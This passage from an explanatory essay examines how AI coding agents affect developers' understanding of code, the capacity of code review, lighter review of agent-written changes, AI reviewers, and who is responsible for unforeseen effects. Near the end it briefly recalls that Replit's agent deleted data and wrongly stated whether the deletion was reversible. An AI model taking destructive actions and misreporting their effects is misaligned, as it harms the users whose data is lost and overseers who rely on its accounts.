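These question benchmarks are also limited to reasons that somebody recorded or could reconstruct, because graders need a reference answer. They would never include a question about why everybody has learned to leave a certain module alone if nobody can reconstruct the reason.

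A better test would repeat the compiler case. Researchers could pick a system whose original developers still work on it, and have an agent and a newly hired engineer each propose designs for the same 50 changes, using the same records. The original developers would then judge which designs fit, without knowing who had proposed them. The changes would also have to build on one another for a year or more, since it took years to ruin the compiler. The sequences in SWE-Maintain are only three tasks long.

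Prediction would be another good test. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, lists surprise among the signs that a team has lost its understanding, as when somebody makes a change expecting one result and sees another. Before each release, an agent could predict how the change will affect the rest of the system, for instance that calls to the payment provider will rise by 2% and response times will stay the same. Over 100 releases, the accuracy of its predictions would show how well it knows the system, and the team could keep the same record for its own engineers.

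Even group A's kind of theory might not cover systemic effects such as the overload at Twitter. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that in large organisations neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. Storey similarly notes that individual people have never needed to understand an entire system, as long as the team knew enough between them.

### What people learn from code they didn't write

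In early 2026, Anthropic, which sells coding agents, ran a randomised study of their effect on learning. It gave 52 mostly junior developers two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

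How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. The four developers who let it do their debugging averaged 24% and were also the slowest. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%, close to the group without AI. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more able developers may have been the ones who asked about concepts.

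This study measured what people learned about a library, while *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured what people knew about their own code. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one small program alone and another with a chatbot, and for a third program only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

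| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found by remembering the original code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

After working with AI, people knew the code less well than after writing it alone, but much better than they knew unfamiliar code. Using AI saved them about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds of searching for faults, but they missed a fifth of the faults instead of about a ninth. People who copied the task description into the chat and the answer into their program were the slowest to find faults.

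Participants sometimes misjudged why they understood something. One found the unfamiliar program easier to read than the AI-written one and thought this was because a human had written it, but an AI had written both.

Neither study used an agent that edits files by itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with such an agent and some with a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets. The agent group produced better games faster, then did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups had to add features without the agent, they did about equally well, with the agent group slightly ahead.

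Balepur and colleagues point out that the agent group's lead reverses when they compare students whose first versions were equally good. That comparison helps explain the result, but it also removes the agent's main benefit, which is better starting code. A manager would care about the unadjusted result, in which that benefit roughly made up for the weaker understanding. Unlike a payment system, the game was also small enough to relearn within the 20 minutes allowed.

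Oertel and colleagues cite smaller studies with mixed results. In one, 15 people worked on an existing codebase, as a newcomer to a team would. GitHub Copilot improved their results on the tasks but not their understanding of the code. Another, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI.

All of these studies measured understanding within an hour or two, mostly on toy programs. The evidence on longer projects is mainly anecdotal. Storey describes a student team that built a product quickly with AI but was stuck by week eight, because simple changes kept breaking unexpected parts and nobody could explain how the parts were supposed to fit together. Student teams also got stuck this way before AI. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' discussions, developers similarly report that they cannot explain code they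 have merged. But practitioners in the study also use AI to regain understanding by having it explain unfamiliar code.

### A team of eight with three times the output

Suppose the web shop's checkout team has eight engineers who each spend five hours a week on reviews, for a total of 40 hours. They used to open 40 pull requests a week, so each pull request could get an hour of review. With agents they open 120, and the same 40 hours allow only 20 minutes for each.

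If the team keeps spending an hour on each change, 80 changes go unreviewed every week. After four weeks, 320 are waiting, enough to fill eight weeks of reviewing. If the team instead divides its time equally among the 120 weekly changes, each gets 20 minutes. It can also sort changes by risk and spend ten minutes on each of 90 routine ones. That takes 15 hours and leaves 50 minutes for each of the other 30, which is close to the original hour, provided that the dangerous changes are among those 30.

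The team could instead spend more time on reviews. At an hour per change, reviewing 120 changes takes each engineer 15 hours a week, and agents should have freed some of that time by writing the code. But each review may take longer than an hour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. If review time rises in proportion, the team needs 134 hours a week instead of 120.

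Agents might also make reviewing faster by answering the reviewer's questions about the surrounding code. For reviewers to get through 120 changes in 40 hours, agents would have to cut the review time per change by two thirds without making reviewers notice less. Halving the time would still leave 40 changes a week unreviewed.

Real teams seem to combine these approaches. At the company He et al. studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but about 2.4 times as many in total (3.1 × 0.68 ÷ 0.89).

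### Are reviewers looking less closely?

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

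*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience with it, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Pull requests also waited 3.5 times as long for a review, which suggests the reviewers were overloaded. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

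A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), makes better models a less likely explanation. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, although only 65% of reviewers showed this pattern. Reviewers may also have learned which changes they could safely trust. To tell whether they did or just became careless, somebody would have to count the faults they let through.

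The two findings can both be true, because more changes can get a review while each review becomes lighter. Other findings conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests than of human ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on them, though the difference was negligible. Such results are also sensitive to definitions. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as the code's author or as a reviewer.

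Review comments are a poor measure of how much attention reviewers pay. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study which found that the median pull request has no comments on any line, regardless of who wrote the pull request.

In surveys, reviewers say they are stricter with changes made by AI. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners whether they would accept various changes without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. For a reorganisation of code that supposedly changes no behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a person and 19.7% from an AI. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, which probably exaggerated the difference. Some respondents had also stopped writing long, educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. That saves time, but newcomers used to learn a system partly from such comments, which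 raises Bainbridge's concern about how the next generation of operators will learn.

### AI reviewers

A second AI could read what the first one wrote. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), reviews involving AI agents tended to finish sooner, though speed is a poor measure of which problems they caught.

The benefit of adding an AI reviewer depends on how much its misses overlap with the engineers'. Suppose the team's engineers catch half of the faults in a 20-minute review, and an AI reviewer also catches half. If their misses are independent, a quarter of the faults get through, but if they miss exactly the same faults, half get through and the AI reviewer has added nothing. The overlap between author and reviewer matters even more when both are AIs.

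All eleven models in Foresight-SWE missed the same one-line defect, so a reviewing model from a different company won't necessarily catch what the coding model missed. But self-review helped the models catch some of their own mistakes, so what a model misses when writing code and what it misses when reviewing it don't overlap completely.

The overlap should shrink if the reviewer works from different information. An AI reviewer that reads the author's explanation first may adopt its assumptions. One that gets the specification, last week's traffic figures and the list of programs that call the service is more likely to ask whether the provider charges twice. A study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that AI reviewers' comments lead to changes less often than human reviewers' comments do. One reason may be that people often already have such information. Developers may also ignore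 AI reviewers' comments more.

Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents who described new review practices, 9% used AI this way, for example to catch common problems so that people could concentrate on design. That seems a sensible way to divide the work of finding faults. It does less to help a second person on the team get to know the change, which is the other purpose of review.

### Who answers for an effect that nobody foresaw?

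If the retry code charges customers twice, the shop owes them a refund, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. It is harder to decide who at the shop should have prevented the mistake.

Many projects hold whoever submits a change responsible for it. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Holding submitters responsible is a clear rule, and it discourages people from submitting code they haven't read.

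AI can also recreate the job that Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the skills it requires. Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only to people who have control. The engineer who approved the retry code could have rejected it, but had only 20 minutes and perhaps no access to the provider's records. Whoever decided to triple the output without adding review time had more control over the outcome. But if the necessary check would have taken five minutes and the engineer skipped it, the blame shifts back to the engineer.

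Sometimes nobody could have known in advance, as with how much load Twitter's service could bear. Blaming someone is useless in such cases, but the shop still needs somebody who can switch the feature off and work out what went wrong. That is much harder if no one on the team can explain the change. The agent can offer an explanation afterwards, but Replit's agent was wrong about whether its deletion was reversible. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* also warns that a plausible AI explanation doesn't necessarily give people lasting understanding.

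The study therefore recommends that teams use review to test whether people understand their changes. Before a risky change goes in, its owner could explain to a colleague, without the agent's help, what it does and how it should affect other services. If the owner can't, the team can split the change into smaller ones or release it to fewer customers. If each explanation takes two people ten minutes, the checkout team's 30 risky changes a week would take ten person-hours, a quarter of the team's review time.
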